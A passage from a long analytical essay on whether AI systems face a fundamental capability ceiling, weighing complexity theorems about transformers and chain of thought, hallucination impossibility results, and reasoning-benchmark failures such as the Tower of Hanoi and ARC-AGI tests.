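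Circuits of this slowly growing depth, with two-input gates, solve a class of problems called NC¹. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), tracking five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because all the others can be converted into it. If a transformer could always track the balls in one pass, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ might even contain every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

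Merrill and colleagues show that three more familiar tasks contain the same puzzle: following a chess game from a list of starting and target squares, working out what a program does to its variables, and keeping track of who has which coin in a story.

Still, the theorem limits transformers only on long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that transformers may solve such problems easily when the input is short. If each round of pairing took four layers, an 80-layer network could do twenty rounds, enough for about a million swaps. A network may not learn this method in training. In the experiments in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers without written steps lost accuracy beyond a certain input length, which grew with the number of layers.

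This is probably the result in this area that most supports the method claim. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call a "potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". Merrill and colleagues found the same limit in state-space models, a rival design that was supposed to be better at keeping track of things. A simple recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries a running state forward, learned the puzzle with a single layer. But recurrent networks are harder to train in parallel, so a company that switched to them would give up some of what made scaling work.

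### What changes when the model writes down its steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper also notes that the proof doesn't apply to a model that can read its own earlier output. Today's chatbots do this, since each token they write becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning therefore makes a thousand passes, one after another. In the ball puzzle, it can write the new order after each swap. Each pass then only has to look up the latest order and apply the next swap, a small job that doesn't grow with the number of swaps.

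*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, a follow-up by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), shows how much writing out steps helps. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, it helps slightly at best. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the ball puzzle and similar tracking problems. If it can grow as any power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

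The proof shows that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, but its written steps record every move and every symbol, so it can work out where the machine is on the tape, find the last time the machine was there, and look up what it wrote. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which positions draw on one another) and a small change to the usual design. Under these assumptions, and with no cap on the number of steps, a transformer can compute anything a computer can.

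Experiments fit the theory well. In *Ceiling of a Task*, small transformers, mostly with four layers, learned a version of the five-object puzzle with 60 possible answers. With written steps, they got every answer right on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased the contents of those steps, accuracy dropped to the predicted ceiling, which approaches 1 in 60 on long lists. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that written steps helped on all three of its hard-to-parallelise tasks, especially in networks with few layers.

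A recent theorem even supports the opposite of the strict claim. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers can solve more problems when they are allowed to write slightly more steps. For an input of length n, for example, some problems need more than n steps but can be solved with about n^1.01. The same is true from any reasonable starting point above n, so there is no length beyond which longer reasoning stops letting transformers solve more problems.

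The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that a small increase in the number of steps lets computers solve no new problems. Padding inputs with blank symbols shows that a further small increase would then add nothing either. Repeating this argument eventually implies that even raising the number of steps to the ninth power would add nothing. That contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that computers with enough extra time can solve more problems. The theorem doesn't establish whether the extra problems include any that people care about.

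A transformer may also fail to learn from examples everything it could compute with ideal settings. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied models that are trained on short chains of reasoning and then given longer ones. Under an idealised theory of training, and with a fixed vocabulary, they proved that written steps can't guarantee success on longer cases of any problem outside TC⁰. So the advantage that Merrill and Sabharwal found may not carry over to cases longer than those in training.

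Kraus and colleagues also found a way around this. They give each memory location its own label and have the model record changes to values, and they prove that with these additions a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length. In experiments, the additions improved performance on longer cases. They change what the model writes but not the transformer design, so the result offers little support for the view that transformers are a dead end. An even easier fix for the ball puzzle is to let the model write and run a five-line program.

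### Does a limit on each token limit the whole answer?

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that the amount of calculation in each pass limits what a language model can do. They estimate this amount at roughly N² × d operations for an input of N tokens and a network of width d. The time hierarchy theorem again implies that some tasks need more. They conclude that a language model can't reliably do such tasks, or check whether another AI agent has done them correctly.

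The bound is reasonable for a single token, but it doesn't carry over to a whole answer. A model that writes T tokens makes T passes, so its total calculation grows with T. Matrix multiplication, one of Sikka and Sikka's examples, requires a long answer. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications, but the answer has a million entries, so the model has to write at least a million tokens. Each entry takes only a thousand multiplications.

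Sikka and Sikka anticipate part of this objection. They reply that every step of a reasoning model is subject to the same bound, and that such models get far too few tokens for many tasks. But a model can split a step that is too big for one pass into smaller ones, which is how a transformer imitates a Turing machine. The second reply is fair, and Merrill and Sabharwal also call a polynomial number of passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice". However, the shortage of tokens is due to cost, and it eases when computation gets cheaper or a developer allows more of it.

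Outside tools weaken the argument further. A model with access to a computer can write a short program to multiply the matrices and run it on an ordinary processor, so the bound on the model's own passes no longer matters much. Tools don't make every problem easy. Sikka and Sikka mention checking that a travelling salesman's route is the shortest possible, and no known method lets any computer or person do that quickly for every map.

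### Must some answers be false?

A language model hallucinates when it confidently states something false or made up. *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved that no language model can avoid this on all possible questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. Take any list of models that a computer could generate, and number the models and all possible questions. Define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

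This proof is valid, but it defines the truth specifically to contradict the models on the list. The definition is also a recipe for computing the answers, so a programmer can use it to write a new program that gets every answer right. If we add that program to the list, we can define a different truth that contradicts the longer list. So no single list of models can handle every conceivable world. The proof doesn't show that any particular body of fact, such as chemistry, is out of reach.

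Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof has a small error. It assigns question k to the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model still gets only one question. Assigning the questions to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix the proof, because each model would then come up infinitely many times.

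But infinitely many errors can be very rare. A model that failed only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many mistakes, yet its error rate would shrink towards zero. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025), Suzuki and colleagues showed that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

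A better example uses an existing problem rather than one invented for the proof. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Mohsin and colleagues deduce that a language model that always answers yes or no to this question must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, we could add a table of corrections and get the program that Turing proved impossible.

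The theorem applies only to a system that always answers. A system could instead run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never give a false answer and would often be useful.

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think that much of what models lack is the willingness to say "I don't know". They agree that pretraining produces errors. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which Karpowicz also summarises, gives a minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. The theorem applies to facts that no pattern helps to predict, such as a stranger's birthday. The minimum is about the share of these facts that appeared exactly once in the training data, so if a fifth of them did, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong.

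Kalai and colleagues then ask why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, and they blame the grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, a guess with probability p of being right would earn p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75 percent. Developers who want honest models could grade them this way. Mohsin and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks, even though they emphasize inevitability.

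A model that answers from a reliable database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise declines to answer would never hallucinate, but it would leave many questions unanswered. Karpowicz's own theorems concern a broadly similar trade-off. He treats a model's internal components as bidders that compete to shape the answer. He proves that when they compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can meet all four of these conditions: report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best answer available.

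Karpowicz's example is a question about trade talks whose outcome the model doesn't know. The model can invent a 15 percent tariff cut, or it can give the honest but slightly unsatisfying answer that it knows about the talks but not how they ended. The result depends on how one divides a model into components and tracks their contributions, and Karpowicz says it isn't a proof that every model or every query must fail. It also doesn't prove that an overconfident answer is false.

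None of this matters much for the strict claim. All of these theorems would still be true if the best models halved their number of false statements every year for the next thirty years.

### Can a machine learn human behaviour from examples?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the bolder claim that building human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and get as many examples as she wants of how people behave in different situations. She must find a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

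They prove that any method that could always do this in a reasonable time could also quickly solve the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but in many cases seem very hard to find. Hardly any computer scientists believe that a fast general method for solving these problems exists. The proof encodes a learning problem already known to be hard as a set of examples of behaviour, so a learner that succeeded on every such set would also solve the hard problem.

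Michael Guerzhoy points out in his reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), that the proof requires the learner to succeed on any distribution of situations and behaviours, including distributions that encode difficult puzzles. Real human behaviour is one particular distribution, and van Rooij and colleagues give no reason to think that it resembles those puzzles. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and allow for inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to favour some patterns over others, which may happen to suit the data.

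This objection seems to me decisive against the theorem as a claim about real AI. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour. If they were photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", the same steps would show that learning to recognise cats is intractable, which engineers disproved years ago. The theorem's target is also very low, and language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Van Rooij could answer that writing is a small part of what people do, and that her theorem concerns how the computation required grows as situations get more complex. That is true, but she would then need evidence that the computation required to learn actual human behaviour grows that way.

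Even if the proof worked, it would support only a version of the human-level claim, restricted to machines that learn from data.

### How much can a prompt convey?

A language model usually has to work out what someone wants from a written request. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove that when the request carries too little information, some error remains however good the model is. Suppose a user might want any of K equally likely tasks, and that the request, after the system has processed it, carries at most B bits of information about which one. The average error is then at least

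α × δ × (1 − (B + 1) / log₂K)

whenever the last bracket is positive. Here α is how often the user's task comes from this set. The quantity δ measures how badly a single response must do, on average, when it tries to serve two of the tasks at once. If one response could serve both perfectly, δ would be zero and confusing them would do no harm. The reasoning is that a model can't respond correctly to different tasks if the requests for them look the same to it.

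With 1,024 possible tasks, log₂K is 10. The minimum error is then half of α × δ for a request that carries four bits about the task, and zero for one that carries nine. If a request carries 1,000 bits, the theorem implies some error only when there are more than 2^1001 possible tasks. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so a long paragraph could in principle carry 1,000 bits about the task. A careless paragraph carries far less, and some things, such as the look of a rash, are hard to put into words at any length.

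Mguni and colleagues give the example of a patient who rates pain from 1 to 10. Every severity within a tenth of the scale gets the same number, so nobody can recover the exact severity from that number alone. This limits a doctor as much as a chatbot, but either can ask another question. If the patient answers on a 100-point scale, each band becomes a tenth as wide, and the minimum error in their formula falls to a hundredth of what it was. Mguni and colleagues suggest that images and external memory may ease the limit, but add that a model still has to compress an image into a finite internal representation.

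A separate proven result concerns safety rules. If a rule forbids a medical system from giving a high probability that a patient needs urgent care, the system will be wrong about patients who do need it, however capable it is. This limit comes from the rule, and whoever wrote the rule can change it.

### Three tests for a claimed limit

The strict claim is about the best AI system, so a theorem that supports it has to cover systems with tools and memory. Merrill and Sabharwal's one-pass theorem doesn't, and neither does the bound on calculation per token. They resemble the 1969 theorems about the perceptron, an early one-layer network. Those theorems were correct, but engineers got around them by adding layers. Turing's result does cover systems with tools and memory, because a model with a calculator, a database and a year to run is still a computer program.

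The theorem also can't show that machines will stay below human level if it limits people equally. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Nobody knows whether it will ever stop, because mathematicians have been unable to settle this question, known as Goldbach's conjecture, since 1742. Some philosophers hold that Gödel's theorem exempts human minds from limits of this kind, but that takes a separate argument. Van Rooij's theorem raises a similar difficulty, since children learn human behaviour from far fewer examples than AI companies use. She could reply that evolution gave children a head start, but an engineer's choice of network and training method might give a machine one too.

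To support the strict claim, a theorem must place the limit at today's level, which is the hardest requirement to meet. It would have to contain some quantity that the best current system has already pushed as far as it can go. None of these theorems does. TC⁰ covers networks of every size, as long as the number of layers is fixed. The proof about false answers applies to any list of models, good or bad, and Mguni's formula has no term for the model's ability. All of these limits already applied to GPT-4, and they did not prevent any of the gains since then.

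## Do failures on reasoning tests reveal a ceiling?

None of the theorems puts a limit at today's level, so people who believe in such a limit often point to experiments. A model that can pass a law exam fails a simple puzzle, and it fails more often as the puzzle gets bigger. Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 make this case best. The failures they report are real, but whether a failure marks a limit depends largely on how later models perform.

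### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, asked two OpenAI models to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. ChatGPT got 55 percent right and GPT-4 got 59 percent. With longer numbers, accuracy fell to almost nothing. The same thing happened with logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and with picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without taking two that are next to each other.

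Dziri and colleagues tested whether the models had failed for lack of training by training an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved nearly all new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when the training data included every step of the working, and when they trained the model for far longer, at a cost of $50,000 with answers alone and $40,000 with worked solutions.

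Dziri and colleagues argue that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen before. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the full multiplication. When a problem needs longer chains of steps than the training data contained, early mistakes carry through to every later step. The researchers conclude that transformers "could be inherently limited" on such problems.

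The scores are out of date, because the models are more than three years old and came out before the first reasoning models. The finding that practice on small problems doesn't guarantee success on large ones has held up better, and it agrees with the theorem by Kraus and colleagues about short and long chains of reasoning. But it describes how a model learns from examples. It doesn't show how large those examples can get, and people can also give the model a calculator.

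### The smaller kiwis

Models scored very well on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, possibly because the questions had leaked into their training data. To investigate this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a set in which each question contains a remark irrelevant to the answer.

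In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
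|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The second column is weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The researchers also acknowledge that the drops from new names and numbers are not significant under the statistical test that Ivanova and colleagues prefer.

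The last column is much stronger evidence, since GPT-4o lost about 32 points because of remarks it should have ignored. Some of the remarks are confusing. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a person might reasonably wonder whether the donated ones count. But o1-preview was plainly wrong to take 10 percent off a shopping bill because prices had been lower the year before.

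The table also shows the weakness shrinking. When questions included irrelevant remarks, GPT-4o got about 37 percent wrong and o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, got about 23 percent wrong. Extra conditions sharply lowered the small models' scores but had no clear effect on o1-preview, although a limit on all language models should have affected it too. The researchers suggest that more training data won't help models reason, because a small model they trained on questions with one extra condition got worse at questions with two. That result is fair, but it covers only one small model and one kind of training.

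### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Apple, is the most famous of these studies. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger one piece at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

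To move N disks, you first move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. The method is easy to state, but the list of moves quickly gets very long. The third column of the table is based on ten tokens per move. The last column shows the chance of a perfect list if the model has a 99.9 percent chance of getting each move right, regardless of the earlier moves.

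| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles of different sizes, with 25 attempts at each size. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

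The researchers were also surprised that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Another surprise was that the models failed at about the same size when the prompt included the full solution method and they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

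### Did the models just run out of room?

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the models understood the puzzle but couldn't, or wouldn't, write out such long answers. At ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 disks but not 13. A 15-disk answer would need five times the limit, so a model's failure to produce one isn't evidence about its reasoning.

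That is correct for the largest puzzles, and Apple's researchers later dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. It doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the whole answer takes about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply explained the collapse by assuming that the models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up the tokens at six or seven disks, where accuracy fell. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen concedes in the corrected version that the collapse comes "well before" the limit.

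Lawsen then suggests that the models choose to stop early. When one user repeated the experiment, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may account for some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. A model that was only saving space would leave the list unfinished rather than make an illegal move near the beginning.

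The Apple data also don't fit well with the idea that small random errors pile up, as in the last column of the table. If Claude solved 95 percent of five-disk puzzles, it made about one error in every 600 moves. At that rate it should have solved about two-thirds of the eight-disk puzzles, but it solved almost none. The errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. Claude even went wrong sooner with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after move 100).

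Apple's researchers found a real weakness. It may have arisen partly because the models stopped reasoning too early on the puzzles that needed the most reasoning. Training can change how long a model keeps working, so this behavior is unlikely to be a permanent limit.

Lawsen's other, more damaging criticism was that the study had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple's researchers removed these cases, but they answer that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Since Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, they suspect that the web has few worked examples of larger River Crossing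 puzzles for a model to learn from.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that the program is well known and probably in the training data, so writing it shows little understanding. They compare a model using tools to a student using software in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

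That objection has some force on the question of whether these models reason as people do. It has very little against critics of the strict claim, because that claim covers systems that use tools. *LEAD* (2026) offers a cleaner way to study the original question. It supplies the solution method, forbids tools, and asks for each move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks. One version of the test shows the model only the current position and asks for a single move, so nothing earlier in the list can interfere with its answer.

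### Nine puzzles and a newer set of models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the Apple experiment to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions). They raised the difficulty in five or six levels and checked every answer with a program. The models performed well at the lowest level, and their performance fell most sharply between the third and fourth.

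The study is valuable because it tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from the Apple paper, alongside later ones such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On puzzles with many conditions or many steps, Claude's performance typically collapsed between the first and third difficulty levels. GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth on most tasks and passed about 80 percent of all tests, while Gemini passed over 70 percent. So within about a year, the collapse had moved to considerably harder puzzles. You would expect this if the point of collapse depends on how good a particular model is, but it is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on the method.

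Progress was uneven, though. GPT-5 Pro did best overall but failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. In Sudoku, almost every model failed at every level. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 passed the easiest level, so rising difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The models had to read and write each grid as a string of 81 characters, and any formatting mistake counted as a failure. These requirements may have made Sudoku harder than it would be on paper.

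Utsho and colleagues argue that a system that really follows a procedure should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse suddenly. This is undermined by their own formula, in which a system that gets each step right with probability p has about a p^L chance of completing L steps. Each extra disk doubles L, so that chance drops sharply. A clerk who followed the procedure but slipped once in a thousand moves would usually succeed with eight disks and almost always fail with 12.

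The exact percentages also warrant some caution, because the program that checks the Checker Jumping puzzle accepts a jump over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid. The paper's worked example for a water-jug puzzle also stops one pour short of its target, which illustrates that people lose track of long procedures too.

### What happened to the lowest scores

The ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation designs to be easy for people and hard for AI, provide the clearest record of how very low scores change over time. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025. That score was not a ceiling for AI, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent in July 2026, a result ARC Prize verified.

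ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive worlds that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and the controls by trying things. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

Many people have seen a higher score for Astra, 99.9 percent. ARC Prize published it on the same day as the 62.7 percent score, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the harness, the program that passes information between the model and the test. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the higher one comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long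 game. Comparing the earlier score of 0.50 percent with 99.9 percent would mix improvement in the model with improvement in the harness, so 62.7 percent is the score to compare with earlier ones.

The 99.9 percent score still matters, because a good harness is part of using a model well. The gap between the two scores suggests that much of Astra's difficulty came from how its memory of the game was handled, which engineers could improve without changing the network.

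### From "fails" to "cannot"

One model's failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that language models cannot do a task. That claim covers every model that anyone will ever build in the same general way, so it needs further evidence. People who design new tests look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on ARC-AGI-3 would have started near zero whether or not language models had a permanent limit.

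Repeated failure is better evidence, and a simple calculation shows how much better. Suppose you think there is one chance in ten that a certain task is beyond all language models. Suppose also that if it isn't, each new generation has an even chance of mastering it. The odds start at 1 to 9 and double with every generation that fails. One failure raises the probability of a real limit only to 18 percent, but five raise it to 78 percent. (If someone chose the task because the current model fails it, that first failure shouldn't count.)

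The calculation assumes that the failures are separate attempts, but five models from companies that all use the same training method are closer to one attempt than to five. The case for a limit is much stronger when a failure persists across different designs and training methods, and with much more computing power. It is stronger still if there is a reason to expect the failure, such as a theorem whose assumptions match the system. The failures above that researchers have retested on later models have mostly shrunk. The Sudoku failure hasn't, but the study tested one set of models with one format, so it is too early to call that failure lasting.

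### Weaknesses that have lasted

Some weaknesses have persisted through several generations of models. A common example is reading the time from a picture of an analogue clock, which children learn to do but models that solve research mathematics have kept getting wrong. This shows that an AI that is good at hard things is not necessarily good at easy ones. But a small network trained only on clock faces could probably learn the skill, so the failure is unlikely to reflect a limit on what machines can do.

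Reliability over long tasks matters far more. GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours on METR's measure, which means it still fails half the time on tasks of that length. Few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. If we assume the model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, it would succeed four times in five on tasks of about 3.6 hours, and 99 times in a hundred on tasks of about ten minutes. The assumption is crude, since real tasks have easy and hard parts, but it shows how a model with a long time horizon can still need constant checking at work.

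The same arithmetic explains why this weakness can last while the models keep improving. Halving the error rate doubles each of these times, so ten minutes becomes twenty. That is progress, but someone who needs a full day's work at 99 percent reliability would barely notice it.

The third weakness is in learning after training. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's numbers before they release it. The model can use whatever is in front of it, including notes from earlier sessions, but a month of work doesn't change the network the way it would change a new employee. Epoch's board-game results also suggest this weakness. It is probably the best candidate for a limit on the present method, because it follows from how companies build and release the models. But a possible remedy is to let the network keep learning, and several of the critics want something like that. The weakness therefore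 supports the method claim much better than the strict one.

### Does each fix stay where it is?

Critics have a good reply to the record of rising scores, which is that developers repair one weakness at a time and the repairs don't carry over to other weaknesses. A company sees its model fail a well-known test, trains it on thousands of similar tasks, and announces a breakthrough, but the model scores near zero again when somebody invents a new test.

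There is decent evidence that failures on reasoning tests reveal a ceiling. In ARC Prize's own results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the original grid puzzles, while a preview version of it scored 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People's scores don't drop like that when a puzzle changes format. In the study by Utsho and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest level of Rubik's Cube, yet it broke down early on several other puzzles.

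Memory tools show the same pattern. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trains state-space models to use an external memory. On one kind of logic problem, a model trained this way could handle chains of 1,000 connected steps, far longer than those in its training. Essentially the same tool led to much less improvement on the Tower of Hanoi, where the length of the answer grows exponentially with the number of disks. That growth may explain some of the difference.

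Other results count against the reply that companies are only patching known failures. GPT-5 Pro did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on most of the nine puzzles, and nobody had trained either model for that study. Some of the puzzles are famous enough to have been in the training data, but a company that only patched known failures would be unlikely to improve on so many at once. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 also rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent in about six months, while the best score on ARC-AGI-2 took fourteen months to rise from 3 to 92.5 percent. If each repair were completely separate, we would have no reason to expect faster progress on later tests. But the two tests differ in difficulty, and we don't know how hard each company worked on them, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

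A better test of the critics' view is how a model does on a new kind of task on the day the test comes out, before anyone can train for it. So far the results favor the critics, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.50 percent. If the next few such tests also start near zero, the method claim will look more plausible, because general intelligence is largely the ability to cope with tasks nobody prepared you for. But those results wouldn't support the strict claim, because a system that can learn one more narrow skill without losing the others has still become more capable.

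## Are there philosophical reasons why machines could go no further?

Philosophers have proposed several arguments about the limits of any possible machine. These would be much harder to refute than a test result, which a new model can overturn within months. Some are meant to show that there are things no machine can do. Others are meant to show only that a machine wouldn't understand what it was doing, even if it could do anything a person can. The strict claim is about capability, so arguments about understanding can't support it.

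### Skill, common sense and the body

Early AI programs applied explicit rules to explicit facts, and some researchers expected quick success. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, a program he had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argues that such troubles were more than temporary. He reasons that a digital computer can handle only definite, separate pieces of information, and everyday life doesn't come in such pieces because almost any fact might matter. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking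 every such possibility, and if it ignored some of them, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

Dreyfus argues that adding rules doesn't help, because the program would need further rules to determine which facts matter when applying them. Language is also circular, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists largely of other words whose meanings also depend on context. People avoid these problems by keeping most facts at the edge of their attention and leaving meanings vague until they need precision.

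Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argues that people know what matters because they have bodies and needs. A knife means different things at dinner, in surgery and in a fight, and a person is already in one of these situations before noticing the knife. He concludes that a machine would need a body to use a natural language.

These claims concern performance, so evidence can count against them. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert also accused him of treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to think no algorithm could do the job.

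A better reply became available once neural networks worked well. Dreyfus assumed that a programmer would have to spell out the facts and rules, but a network learns from examples, so nobody has to list what might be relevant. A language model also doesn't have to settle the meaning of one word before interpreting the next, because each layer updates them all together. These networks still run on computers that do arithmetic on discrete numbers, so discrete hardware doesn't force a program to treat language rigidly. In 1972, Dreyfus had declined to rule out a "child computer" that learned gradually, though he doubted it would work.

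Language models also use natural language without bodies. A defender of Dreyfus could say that the models get their sense of what matters from the people who wrote their training text, and those people had bodies. That is probably true, but then the machine doesn't need a body of its own. Dreyfus's view holds up better for physical skill, where AI is still weak, though the best score on the simulated two-armed robot test has risen sharply.

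### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas based his argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build a formula, G, which amounts to "This formula cannot be proved in this system". He showed that if the system proved G, it would also prove a contradiction, so a consistent system can't prove G. Since that is what G states, G is true.

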